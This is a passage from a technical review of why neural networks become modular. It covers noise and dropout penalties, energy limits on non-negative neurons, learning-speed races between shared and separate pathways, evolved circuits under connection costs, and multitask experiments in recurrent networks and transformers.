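This equals 2 for both layouts of the copying network. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, derived the same expression from dropout, which switches off hidden units at random during training. They proved that the product of incoming and outgoing weight size is the same for every unit in an optimal network, but this does not determine what information each unit carries.

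The rule can even give mixing a lower penalty than separation. When the copying network has three hidden units, the best separate layout puts x₁ in one unit and splits x₂ between the other two, for a penalty of 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5. Three units that share the copying equally, with weight vectors 120 degrees apart, have a penalty of 3 × (⅔)² ≈ 1.33, and at least two of them must mix the inputs. *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2019) extends the analysis of dropout to deep linear networks and leaves nonlinear activation functions as an open question.

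### Modules in nonlinear networks

Simulations suggest that nonlinearity changes the answer. Qian and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 units on four randomly generated functions, each with its own input drawn uniformly between −2 and 2. The activation function left positive values unchanged and multiplied negative ones by 0.1. They grouped the neurons in each layer by the similarity of their incoming weights to detect modules. They found four clear groups with α = 1 and α = 2, and none with α = 0. In this task, separate wiring implies separate function, because a group that receives only one input can compute only functions of that input.

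Dropout with a 5% chance of silencing each unit had a similar effect, as the derivation suggests, because the variance of dropout noise grows with the square of the activity. A linear network with α = 2 kept dense connections, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of nonlinearity, because the linear network also had no biases and only had to copy its inputs.

The nonlinear case has no exact derivation, so Qian and colleagues approximate it by scaling each unit's penalty according to the slope of its activation function. If the approximation holds, activation functions that level off should weaken the pressure toward modularity, and networks with tanh and sigmoid activations did turn out less modular. But the measure Qian and colleagues used only detects groups of individual neurons. Saha and colleagues found separable computations in tanh networks after rotating the activations,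 so these networks may have scored lower partly because their modules don't line up with individual neurons.

The added-loss formula also works as a penalty in a network without noise. The researchers summed it over the layers, ignoring how noise would build up between them, and again obtained four groups. Penalising activity alone also produced modules but left some neurons permanently inactive. Weighting the activity by the outgoing weights avoids this, because a neuron with tiny outgoing weights incurs almost no penalty and can become active again.

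In a harder version, the task required two of the four channels to mix, and the penalty confined the mixing to the one layer where it was needed. When the channels had to mix before the nonlinear functions, the first layer had three groups and the later layers had four. When they had to mix after these functions, the network kept four groups until the last layer.

This separation has two costs. Stronger noise makes the groups clearer but raises the test error, and in small networks the two effects were roughly in balance at σ = 0.1, the value used in the main simulation. The larger cost is data. To separate the channels, the network has to learn that an output does not change with the other inputs, which requires examples close enough together to estimate a slope in every direction. If the inputs fill a cube of side L in D dimensions, and slopes are reliable only within a small cube of side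 d, the number of examples needed is about

N ≈ βD (L/d)^D

where β allows for noise and curvature. With L/d = 10, going from two dimensions to four raises N from 200β to 40,000β. In the simulations, too, the amount of data at which modules appeared grew exponentially with D. A learner that already knew the channels were separate would need only enough data for one function.

With enough training data, networks trained with the new penalty tolerated noise better than networks trained with weight decay. The gains were more striking in networks wired into modules by hand before training. One task was to learn a bell-shaped function of two inputs from two opposite quadrants of a disc. A network that processed each input separately before combining them was about as accurate in the two unseen quadrants as in the two it had trained on, while a fully connected network was much worse in the unseen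 ones. However, two or three of every 20 modular networks learned a different function that fitted the training quadrants equally well. When each module had only one layer, the connected layers above did part of the nonlinear computation, but modules with two or more layers usually did it all.

These experiments support the claims that noise can create modules and that modules help a network generalise, but they do not show that modules created by noise help it generalise. The theory also predicts that dropout should make ReLU networks (those whose units return zero for negative inputs) more modular whenever the task can be split into separate parts and data are plentiful. Since dropout is a standard technique, researchers can test this in much larger networks by training otherwise identical networks with and without it.

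### Non-negative neurons and the corners of the data

The energy argument is somewhat more exact than the noise theory. Real neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) argues that these two constraints lead each neuron to encode a single variable. The proof assumed that the variables were statistically independent. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) replaced that assumption with a much weaker one about which combinations of values occur.

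In one theory, a network encodes each example in activities that are weighted sums of the variables plus constant biases. The activities are never negative, and the network decodes the variables from them perfectly. The optimal network meets these conditions with the smallest sum of mean squared activity and a penalty on squared weights.

Suppose two uncorrelated variables, s₁ and s₂, each have mean zero and range from −1 to 1. A mixed neuron with activity s₁ + s₂ + b could be replaced by two neurons with activities s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1. If V₁ and V₂ are the variances of s₁ and s₂, the mean squared activity is V₁ + V₂ + b² for the mixed neuron and V₁ + V₂ + 2 for the pair. Mixing therefore saves energy when b² is less than 2. The bias b must be just large enough to keep the mixed neuron's activity from going negative, so it depends on the lowest value of s₁ + s₂.

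If the data are the four corners (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the lowest sum is −2, so b = 2 and b² = 4, and using separate neurons gives a lower loss. If the data are instead (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), each variable has the same range and the two are still uncorrelated, but they never reach their minimums together. The lowest sum is then −1, so b² = 1, and mixing gives a lower loss.

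The general condition for two variables is that separation is optimal when

[min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)]² + 2w₁w₂⟨s₁s₂⟩ > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

for every pair of nonzero weights w₁ and w₂, where ⟨s₁s₂⟩ is the average product. (This measures the variables from their means, with signs chosen so that the negative extreme is never farther out than the positive one.) In geometric terms, the data define an ellipse, and separation is optimal when the smallest convex shape around the data encloses it. In the example, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. A square encloses it, and the diamond formed by the second data set does not. If the data fill the square and someone trims all four corners equally, separation remains optimal until s₁ + s₂ no longer reaches −1.41. The strength of the weight penalty makes no difference.

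Correlation between variables need not lead to mixing if every extreme combination of their values occurs in the data. Dorrell and colleagues confirmed this condition in linear networks, where removing one critical data point switched the optimum from separate to mixed. They then trained nonlinear networks on images with one lit pixel to output the pixel's region and its position within that region. When these two variables were independent, networks with ReLU units and penalties on activity and weights represented them in separate hidden neurons. Removing corner combinations, where both variables are extreme, produced a lot of mixing. Removing combinations from the middle, or adding correlation while keeping the corners, produced much less mixing for the same amount of statistical dependence.

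Recurrent networks behaved similarly. In one experiment, a network tracked its own position and its displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in others it was at one of two fixed places. The network kept position and displacement in separate neurons until every room had fixed rewards, when some combinations of the two became impossible. Another experiment showed how modularity can be mismeasured. A network tracked three objects with separate neurons, but an observer who knew of only two would have classed the third object's neurons as mixed, because the objects' positions were correlated.

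On sparse data, where only one variable is active at a time, the energy theory favours mixing, whereas Poisson noise in the linear network favoured separation. They differ because the linear network could use negative activity and needed no bias, while most of the energy saved by mixing non-negative neurons comes from reducing the bias. In the networks of Saha and colleagues, 74% of units specialised in one of the two tasks described earlier when the activation function was softplus, which never goes negative, compared with 30% for tanh. This is only weak evidence that sign matters, because the two functions also differ in shape.

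Two limits of the theory matter for networks with several tasks. First, it covers the variables that neurons encode, but not the operations the network performs on them. A network could keep a and b in separate neurons and still add and multiply them with the same later weights. Second, the theory requires perfect decoding, so one rare example can change whether the optimal network separates or mixes the variables. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some decoding error, very rare examples no longer affected the optimal network. Extreme combinations of variables are often rare in realistic data, so the relaxed theory would predict mixing even when they occasionally occur. This prediction would be wrong if networks with non-negative, energy-limited neurons kept such variables separate.

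The simulation with four functions drew its inputs independently, so every corner was present. Repeating it without the corners but with the same noise would test whether noise alone is enough to keep the modules separate. If the energy argument carries over, some of the modules should merge.

### The race between shared and separate pathways

Both arguments so far compare finished networks, but the path gradient descent takes during training can lead to a different layout from the one those comparisons favour. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) analysed this path in *The Neural Race Reduction* for gated deep linear networks, which are stacks of linear layers with switches that turn parts of the network on or off for each example.

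In the main task, the network receives each example through one of M groups of input units and must produce its output through one of M groups of output units. This gives M² routes, all requiring the same mapping. Each input and output group has its own weights. The hidden layer can use a separate pathway for each route, one shared pathway for all routes, or something in between.

The gradient for a set of weights is a sum over all the routes that pass through it, so weights on a busy pathway change faster. Let P be the number of routes that share a hidden pathway, B₁ the strength of the weights leading into and out of it, and B₂ the strength of the hidden weights. For each independent component of the mapping,

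τ dB₁/dt = (√P/M²) B₁B₂ [S − B₂B₁²D]

τ dB₂/dt = (P/M²) B₁² [S − B₂B₁²D]

S measures the correlation between inputs and targets, D measures the variance of the inputs, and τ sets the overall time scale. If there are ten groups on each side and each route has its own pathway, P = 1 and both leading factors are 0.01. If all 100 routes share one pathway, the factors are 0.1 for the outer weights and 1 for the hidden weights.

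When shared and dedicated pathways feed the same outputs, they learn from the same remaining error, and the shared pathway removes most of it before the others have grown. This outcome depends on small initial weights. Suppose two pathways grow exponentially, one twice as fast as the other. If both start at 0.001, the slow one is only at 0.03 when the fast one reaches 1. If both start at 0.5, the slow one is at 0.71 by then, and both end up removing part of the error.

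Saxe and colleagues found this dependence in their simulations. Networks with small initial weights learned a shared representation and could handle untrained routes once training covered about 40% of all routes. The threshold was the same for 10,000 routes with handwritten digits and 1,600 routes with small photographs. Networks with large initial weights learned the trained routes equally well but formed no shared representation and failed on the rest. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (2026) reports a related pattern in networks that learn one task, then a second, then the first again. With large initial weights, a modular and an undivided architecture developed similar representations. Interference was greatest in the undivided network with small initial weights, especially when the tasks were similar but not identical.

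A weak point of the race theory is that researchers set the switches by hand. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) removed this assumption for ReLU networks, in which each unit is its own switch. The networks received an object's identity and a context, and had to list the object's properties. Some properties held in every context and others in only one. With three contexts, no neuron served only one context, although giving each context its own neurons would have been an obvious solution. The network behaved exactly like one with a common pathway that was always active and three further pathways, each active in two of the three contexts. A version with one pathway per context learned more slowly. With C contexts, each of the further pathways was active in C − 1 of them, so adding contexts increased sharing. Adding a second hidden layer did not separate the contexts, and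 the first layer became common to all of them.

This is the clearest theoretical case for the view that more tasks lead to more sharing, but it applies to structured tasks with overlapping answers, small initial weights and no regulariser. It also seems to conflict with an earlier finding by Csordás and colleagues that networks computing a+b and c+d learned addition twice. Under the race theory, this may be because each pair of numbers always led to its own output. The routes never crossed, so sharing an adder would have sped up learning only in the hidden weights. If that is right, training networks to report each pair's sum at either output should produce one adder. If they still learned addition twice, the theory would not extend to ordinary networks with standard initial weights.

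### Tasks that overlap only in part

Sharing helped in the routing task because every route required the same mapping, but it can do harm when two tasks are merely correlated. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) studies linear networks that receive an object's features, such as size, shape and colour, along with a label unique to that object. Some outputs depend only on the features, and others are unique to the object. A network that predicted the feature-dependent outputs from the features alone could generalise from very few examples. Three binary features give eight possible objects, and four random examples determine the feature mapping 91% of the time.

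A fully connected network does not learn to predict the feature-based outputs from the features alone, whatever the mix of features and labels. The labels also predict those outputs, so gradient descent gives weight to both. With eight objects and one label each, the features supply 8/9 of the answer and the labels 1/9. Splitting the hidden layer by output does not prevent this. The network learns to use the features alone only if the designer separates both the inputs and the outputs perfectly, without misplacing even one label.

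Similar interference appeared in image networks that read three handwritten digits side by side. The networks had to identify each digit and also classify the whole number as one of 1,000 classes. Only a network with separate convolutional layers for the two outputs identified the digits well on new images. In the network without this separation, error on the digits could not fall until error on the whole number had fallen.

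Activity noise might break such a link, since it penalises units that carry more than they need. Neither theory predicts whether it could overcome the race, because the noise derivation concerns the loss of a layout and the race concerns how quickly a network learns one. An experiment could test this by combining partly overlapping tasks, small initial weights and activity noise, and measuring separation throughout training. If both theories hold, sharing should appear while the error is still falling, and separate parts should emerge after it levels off. If separate parts never emerge even though the separate layout has the lower total loss, then a lower loss is not enough to produce separation, and designers would have to change the starting point or the wiring instead.

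## Simulated evolution with changing goals and connection costs

Simulated evolution searches for a network without gradients. It scores a population of candidate networks on a task, copies the better ones with small random changes (mutations), and repeats. Biologists use it to study why living things are modular. In its basic form, however, it produces tangled designs, which the forum post *Evolution of Modularity* calls "a mess". Two studies found conditions under which modules evolve, and most later work starts from one of them.

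### Goals that share parts

Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, evolved circuits of NAND gates, which output false only when both inputs are true. Every 20 generations, the goal switched between two functions of four inputs:

G₁ = (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w)

G₂ = (x XOR y) OR (z XOR w)

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. One goal combines two XORs with AND and the other combines them with OR, so the goals disagree when exactly one of the XORs is true, which happens for 8 of the 16 possible inputs. A circuit that is perfect on one goal therefore gets half the answers wrong on the other. But if the circuit has a separate part for each XOR, little of it has to change when the goal does. An XOR takes four NAND gates, an AND takes two and an OR takes three, so the eight gates in the two XORs can stay the same and only the last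 two or three have to change.

With these alternating goals, the circuits evolved modules for the parts the goals shared and adapted quickly after each switch. With a fixed goal, evolution produced non-modular circuits, and modular circuits lost their modularity once the goal stopped changing. Switching between unrelated goals did not produce modules either.

This experiment doesn't reward modularity directly. After the goal switches, circuits only a few mutations away from meeting the new goal leave the most descendants, so after many switches the survivors come from circuits that were close to both goals. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, later built a model simple enough to solve with equations, which also suggests why changing goals can speed up evolution.

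Alternating goals do not always produce modularity. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulated gene networks with alternating targets that did not become modular at any setting, even when the alternating target involved only half of the relevant genes. Modules can also evolve without alternating goals. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) required one network to produce new patterns of gene activity while preserving its old ones. Modularity arose because it kept the patterns from interfering with one another. This setup is closer to training one network on several tasks than Kashtan and Alon's experiment, in which circuits never had to satisfy both goals at once.

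### A cost for connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, asked whether modules could evolve under a fixed goal if connections had a cost, as they do in a brain. Their networks received an eight-pixel image and had to detect whether certain patterns, called objects, appeared on both the left and the right half. One group of populations was selected for performance alone, and the other was also selected for low connection cost, measured as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. The cost affected only a quarter of selection decisions, so performance still mattered more. Each group had 50 trials, and each trial evolved 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations.

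The researchers then tested how fast networks adapted to a new goal. They took 50 networks of each kind that had perfect scores, changed the goal from "both sides" to "either side", and counted the generations until performance was perfect again. They also tested the reverse change, from "either side" to "both sides".

| Measure | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
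| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in different groups | 0% | 56% |
| Trials with neurons that exactly solve the left and right halves | 0% | 39% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt, "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt, "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

To find out why the connection cost produced modularity, Clune and colleagues searched for the best-performing network at each combination of cost and modularity. They found perfect networks at almost every combination, so selection for performance alone did not favour modular ones. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were modular. The effect depended on selection, since making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one did not reduce the number of connections or produce modules.

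Connection length was not essential. Counting connections instead of measuring their length gave similar results, and so did shuffling the positions of the inputs, which removed the advantage of having each half's pixels close together. Combining the connection cost with alternating goals raised modularity further. When the goals changed too slowly to have much effect, the connection cost alone produced more modularity than the changing goals did.

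The evidence is better for structural modularity than for functional modularity. The 56% figure comes from dividing the wiring into two groups and checking where the inputs fall. The 39% figure is more informative about function, because it requires neurons whose outputs answer each half of the problem. Neither is an ablation test, and many networks evolved under the connection cost passed neither check. A high Q doesn't show that a network has divided its task into parts, because the cost also raised Q on a task that required combining information from all eight pixels, though by less than on the divisible task.

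The adaptation test has a confound because the connection cost still applied after the goal changed. The networks that adapted faster were more modular, but they also had fewer connections to adjust and continued to evolve under different selection from the slower networks. In related simulations, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that connection costs also produce hierarchy, which speeds up adaptation even after controlling for modularity. A cleaner test would apply the cost to both kinds of network, or to neither, after the goal changes. If the modular networks still adapted faster, their organisation would explain more of the difference.

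### Would gradient descent give the same result?

Alternating goals have a different effect under gradient descent. Suppose that the goal switches at every small training step. With squared error, the network is then effectively training on the average of the two goals. If A and B are the two XORs, with 1 for true and 0 for false, G₁ is AB and G₂ is A + B − AB. Their average is

½[AB + (A + B − AB)] = ½(A + B)

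So rapid switching amounts to a fixed goal. With slower switching, the network has time to learn each goal in turn, but it may overwrite the first while learning the second. A modular layout might relearn faster, but there is no population of rival networks to select it from. Some pressure towards modules could remain, because weights that serve both goals in the same way would receive more consistent updates than the rest. Experiments that train ordinary networks on tasks one after another could test whether this pressure is enough to produce modules.

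A connection cost is also harder to apply in gradient training than in simulated evolution. A mutation can lower the cost in one step by deleting a connection, but the number of connections has no useful gradient. Gradient training therefore needs a substitute, such as the length-based penalty that Liu and colleagues used. Ordinary weight decay is a poor substitute, since it favoured neither the mixed nor the separate layout in the linear copying network.

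Scale is another difference. The image-recognition networks had at most 129 weights and biases, all restricted to a few whole-number values. Clune and colleagues report that the main results held with real-valued weights, but the search still used mutation.

Early results for networks that learn are mixed. Clune and colleagues cite Jacobs and Jordan (1992), *Computational consequences of a bias toward short connections*, in which one learning algorithm produced more modularity when it also minimised connection length. Bullinaria (2001), in *Simulating the evolution of modular neural systems*, did not reproduce this result with other learning algorithms. The choice of learning algorithm can therefore determine whether a connection cost produces modules.

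### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared evolved networks with gradient-trained networks that give the same outputs. The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by taking each pixel's position and returning its colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked, and the software mutated or crossed the networks behind them to make the next 15. The networks started small and grew over generations. There was no target picture, so a visitor might start with an egg and end up with a teapot.

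The researchers took an evolved network that drew a skull and converted it into an ordinary layered network that computed the same function. They then trained the same architecture from random weights by gradient descent to reproduce the picture, and its skull looked identical to the evolved network's.

Because every input is a position in the picture, each neuron's activity can be drawn as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in an early layer and persisted, and different neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network could make the skull open its mouth or wink, while similar changes in the trained network distorted the picture. Networks for images of a butterfly and an apple showed the same contrast, which remained when standard ReLU networks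 were trained instead.

Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's organisation "unified" and "factored", terms that roughly correspond to reuse and specialisation. The network uses one mechanism for both sides of the skull and has separate controls for separate features. The trained network seems to have learned the two sides separately, much as the networks of Csordás and colleagues learned addition twice.

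This comparison shows that networks with identical outputs can be organised very differently, but it does not isolate the cause. The evolved network grew from a simple one, acquired symmetry before its output looked like a skull, and never had a fixed target. It was also sparsely wired, while the trained network was fully connected between layers. Gradient descent on the original sparse wiring failed to reproduce the skull in all three attempts.

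In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), Do, Shah and colleagues later preserved more of the evolved structure. They kept the weights of exactly 0 or 1, which encoded the wiring pattern, and retrained the others from random values. With suitable settings, gradient descent then produced partly reusable features, many of them symmetric. The researchers also pruned a dense trained network from 5,477 weights to 343 by repeatedly removing neurons that duplicated others and retraining. This produced clearer features than other pruning methods did at the same network size.

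Wiring may therefore explain part of the contrast, but the score that Do and colleagues used is a weak measure of modularity. It counts the weights that can change slightly while a vision-language model still recognises the object, so it would also count weights that do nothing.

The absence of a fixed target may matter more than the difference between mutation and gradients. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same kind of evolutionary algorithm, given Picbreeder images as explicit targets, produced networks with far more neurons and connections than the original networks. Human choice may matter too. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated Picbreeder with vision-language models choosing the pictures instead of people. The resulting skull network was less disorganised than the gradient-trained one, but it lacked separate controls for features such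 as the mouth and eyes.

The evidence is also limited to three selected pictures, judged mostly by eye, with no double dissociation test. Each network draws only one picture, so the comparison cannot show how a network would divide several tasks.

Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network had hidden modules that did not line up with its neurons. They transformed its activations with a standard statistical method and also changed its weights along random directions. The transformation made the network look only slightly more organised, and the random changes still distorted the skull. But trying random directions is a poor way to find rare modules. In the networks of Saha and colleagues, random linear maps did not reveal a separation that trained ones did. If a trained map isolated the mouth or eyes in the gradient-trained skull, then part of the apparent disorder came from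 looking at individual neurons.

### From regularisation to generalisation

In online discussions of AI, people often extrapolate from the two evolution studies to argue informally that regularisers such as weight penalties and dropout improve generalisation by making networks modular. They reason that modular networks adapt better to new problems and so generalise better.

The evolution studies support only part of the first step. They show that a connection cost can make small evolved networks modular, but not that every regulariser does so under gradient descent. The evidence for dropout comes from separate work by Qian and colleagues, who found modules in small networks trained with it.

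The second step treats fast adaptation to a new goal as if it were generalisation, which usually means giving correct answers to inputs that were not in the training data. Clune and colleagues measured how quickly networks evolved to meet a new goal. Their networks had already seen all 256 possible images, so there were no new inputs to test them on. The new goal also used the same two subproblems as the old one. The results show that modular networks adapt faster when the new problem has parts that match their modules.

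Lehman and Stanley (2026) later tested something similar with gradient descent in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They repeatedly trained the Picbreeder networks and their gradient-trained counterparts to change one part of a picture and then change it back, and measured the damage to the rest of the picture. The evolved networks forgot less when the change fitted their organisation, such as opening the skull's mouth. When the change was an X painted on one side of the skull, every kind of network forgot a lot.

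Lehman and Stanley also trained new networks with an extra loss that encouraged symmetric internal activity, applied only before the cycles of retraining began. On one butterfly task, this reduced forgetting by 47% compared with ordinary training, averaged over 20 random seeds. Encouraging the wrong symmetry made forgetting worse. A training choice can therefore organise a network in a way that helps later learning, but here the researchers already knew which symmetry to encourage, and a general penalty on weights doesn't include that information.

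This conclusion requires evidence that modularity itself improves generalisation. A regulariser could improve generalisation another way, for instance by making the learned function smoother, and produce modules as a side effect. Researchers could test this by training networks with the same regulariser, selecting pairs with equal training accuracy but different functional modularity, and comparing them on unseen inputs. If the more modular networks did no better, modularity would be a poor explanation of why the regulariser works.

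## Experiments that vary the tasks and train them together or apart

Researchers can influence a network's internal organisation by changing the training data while keeping the loss and the architecture the same. They can vary how many tasks the data contains and how different those tasks are, and they can train one network on all the tasks or a separate network on each.

These experiments bear on three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that joint training helps performance, so that a network needs less data or fewer weights to learn each task. Accuracy scores are enough to test this. The second is that joint training produces shared parts. Testing this requires finding the parts and showing that several tasks depend on them. The third is that joint training produces modules. Testing this requires a double dissociation and a comparison with networks that did not train on the tasks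 jointly.

The mixed version of the small network that computes a+b and ab has shared parts but no modules, and you can't tell from its layout whether learning the two tasks together was faster than learning them separately. A network can also have modules and still share parts between tasks, as when several tasks use one squaring circuit.

### Many cognitive tasks in one recurrent network

Much of the evidence on task diversity comes from neuroscientists who train recurrent networks on simplified laboratory tests of memory and decision-making. Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019), in *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, trained a single network on 20 related tasks. The network's activity formed clusters that supported building tasks from common subtasks. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks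 utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, looked for the mechanism behind this.

Their networks learned up to 15 tasks. On each trial, a network receives a signal to wait or respond, up to two directions on a circle, and a rule signal that specifies the task. It has to respond with a direction. In MemoryPro, a direction appears and disappears, and after a delay the network responds in the same direction. In MemoryAnti, it responds in the opposite direction.

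The researchers looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that do not change as long as the inputs stay the same. During the delay, a network trained only on MemoryPro has a ring of them. Activity near the ring moves onto it but hardly drifts along it, so the position on the ring stores the direction. Driscoll and colleagues use the term *dynamical motif* for a recurring pattern of activity, like this one, that carries out a particular computation.

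They then trained a network on both tasks, interleaving batches of the two, and changed the rule signal in small steps from one task to the other. The ring persisted at every step, which indicates that both tasks use the same ring. The tasks diverge only while the direction is visible, when an unstable fixed point pushes activity towards one place in MemoryPro and another in MemoryAnti. After that, both tasks use the shared ring for the memory and the response.

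This is reuse as well as sharing, because the mechanism performs the same operation in both tasks. The networks of Csordás and colleagues instead learned addition twice, probably because each sum had its own inputs and outputs, whereas MemoryPro and MemoryAnti use the same inputs and outputs.

Limited capacity does not explain the sharing. Driscoll and colleagues expected that it might, but when they trained networks that were nearly ten times larger and had no noise, these still shared their motifs. This result fits the race theory better than the simple argument that networks share parts because they run out of units, since a part that serves both tasks receives training from both.

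The evidence for modules comes from the networks trained on 15 tasks. The researchers divided each task into periods, such as seeing a stimulus or remembering it, and measured how much each unit's activity varied with the stimulus in each period. Units with similar profiles formed clusters. When the activation function allowed only positive activity, these clusters implemented the motifs, and switching one off caused selective deficits. The modules therefore correspond to subtasks, and a task with several subtasks uses several modules.

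It is less clear that the variety of tasks caused the clustering. The standard networks in this study used softplus units, whose activity cannot be negative, and their training penalised squared activity and squared weights. Dorrell and colleagues showed that under closely related conditions, specialised neurons can incur a smaller penalty than mixed ones. In similar networks with tanh units, Saha and colleagues found the separation mostly in directions of activity rather than in individual units. To isolate the effect of task variety, researchers would have to keep the units and penalties fixed and add tasks one at a time.

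Overlap between tasks seems to matter more than their number. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks, each trained on five decision tasks at once. Each task occupied a subspace, meaning the set of directions in which activity varied while the network received its instructions. Four of the tasks had largely overlapping subspaces, though one of them offered a third option and needed an extra dimension for it. The fifth task presented its options in sequence, which required working memory, and it used a subspace nearly perpendicular to the others. Joint training therefore produced both shared and separate subspaces in the same network, depending on what each task required.

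### Memorising sources or applying a general rule

More varied data can change both the method a network uses and where in the network it runs. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers to predict the next item in sequences from K random sources. Each source is a table that gives the probability of each possible next state for each of ten current states. The researchers drew the K tables before training and kept them fixed, so K measures the diversity of the data.

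There are two good ways to make the prediction. Suppose the current state is 3, and 7 followed four of the five earlier 3s in the sequence. A network that applies the general rule gives 7 a probability of about 0.8. This works for any source, including one not in the training data. A network that memorises uses the sequence to identify which of the K tables produced it, then retrieves the probabilities from its weights. It can predict well from a shorter sequence, but it fails on new sources.

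Networks trained on fewer than about 94 sources memorised them. Above that number, they abruptly learned the general rule. The change was close to all-or-nothing. When the researchers trained 64 networks on 94 sources, varying only the random seed, each network either learned the rule quickly or did not learn it at all during the experiment. But the rule did not always last. Networks with more than 94 sources but fewer than about 7,000 eventually switched to memorising if training continued, because memorising can reach a lower training loss. (The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation from how long the rule survived at smaller values of K.)

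Gibson and colleagues traced the circuit behind each method. For the general rule, the first attention layer records which state came before each state. The second attention layer uses these records to find earlier occurrences of the current state and average the states that followed them. For memorising, the first layer encodes every pair of neighbouring states, and the second averages these codes into a single vector that identifies the source. A feedforward block then combines this vector with the current state to make the prediction. When the researchers replaced one sequence's vector with another's, the network's predictions matched the other sequence's source.

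When the network memorises, all the sources run through the same encoder, averaging step and decoder, and only the vector and the stored probabilities differ between them. The circuit for the rule is clearly shared too, since one mechanism serves every source and holds no information about any of them. The circuits therefore do not support describing the move from memorising to the rule as a move from separate parts to shared ones. Memorising would be a local organisation only if the decoder stored each source's table in separate weights, so that deleting a few weights removed one source and spared the others. Swapping vectors cannot test this because it leaves the weights unchanged.

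So greater diversity replaced one shared circuit with another. Reuse increased because the circuit for the general rule applies the same operation to every source, while the memorising circuit retrieves different information for each.

The threshold near 94 depends on which circuit forms first. Learning the general rule takes about the same time for any number of sources, while memorising takes longer as sources are added. The circuit that predicts better early in training then receives more of the gradient, and the other stops developing. Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how fast each circuit formed. When they slowed the learning of a component that the general rule needs, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by supplying the identity of the source directly, the threshold rose about tenfold.

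This resembles the race between shared and separate pathways in the theory of Saxe and colleagues, and here experiments provide evidence that the race decides the outcome. Claims about how diversity affects a network's organisation also need to specify how long the network was trained. The same network with 1,000 sources could appear to rely on general rules at one point in training and on memorisation later.

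### How much data the tasks save one another

If tasks share a mechanism, examples of one should help the network learn the others. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) based a measurement on this idea in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*. They trained networks to add a sequence of numbers modulo m and treated each sequence length as a separate task. A network that learned to add one number at a time could use the same step for every length.

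The researchers searched for the smallest number of training examples with which a network could learn the task. A number of examples counted as enough if at least one of 15 training runs, covering three learning rates and five random seeds, succeeded. They did this for each length n on its own, which gives Nₙ, and for a single network trained on all lengths from 2 to L, which gives N_joint. The *sharing factor* is

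κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint

If κ is well above 1, examples of one length help with the others. If it is near 1, the network gains nothing from learning the lengths together. If it is below 1, separate networks would need fewer examples in total than the joint one.

For example, an LSTM trained to add numbers modulo 5 from only the final answer needs about 2,000 examples to learn sequences of length 5 and about 5,900 for length 10. A network trained on all lengths from 2 to 10 needs only 707. Learned separately, lengths 5 and 10 need about 7,900 examples in total, so κ is at least 7,900/707, or about 11, before counting the other seven lengths.

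A transformer trained with chain of thought, which writes out the running totals after reading the whole sequence, behaves in the opposite way. For the sequence 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 modulo 5, the running totals are 2, 3, 3, 1, 0. The transformer needs about 33 examples to learn length 5 and about 30 to learn length 10, but roughly 1,100 to learn all lengths up to 10 together. If each of the nine lengths took about 30 examples separately, the total would be 270, and κ would be about 0.25. Ebrahimi and colleagues report measuring 0.28.

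They also tested an aligned format, in which the network gives the running total at each number as it reads it. Besides the transformer and the LSTM, they tested two state-space models, which update an internal state at each step. One was Mamba. The other, a dense state-space model, multiplies its state by a full matrix that depends on the input. The results for addition modulo 5 were:

| Network | Final answer only | Chain of thought | Aligned running totals |
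|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Near or below 1 | 0.28 | Near or below 1 |
| Mamba | Slightly higher than the transformer | Well below 1 | Slightly higher than the transformer |
| LSTM and dense state-space model | Far above 1 | Near 1 | Far above 1 |

The pattern was similar when the researchers replaced addition with composing permutations, and when they used transformers modelled on Llama 3 and Pythia. With chain of thought, the recurrent networks lost their advantage, probably because they have to remember the entire sequence before they can write the first total.

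A high sharing factor was associated with success on longer sequences, which makes sense because a network that can repeat a step ten times can usually repeat it twenty times. The LSTM that learned lengths up to 10 from final answers scored 0.93 on sequences of length 20, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The transformers stayed within 0.04 of chance on sequences twice as long as those in training, whatever the format or modulus.

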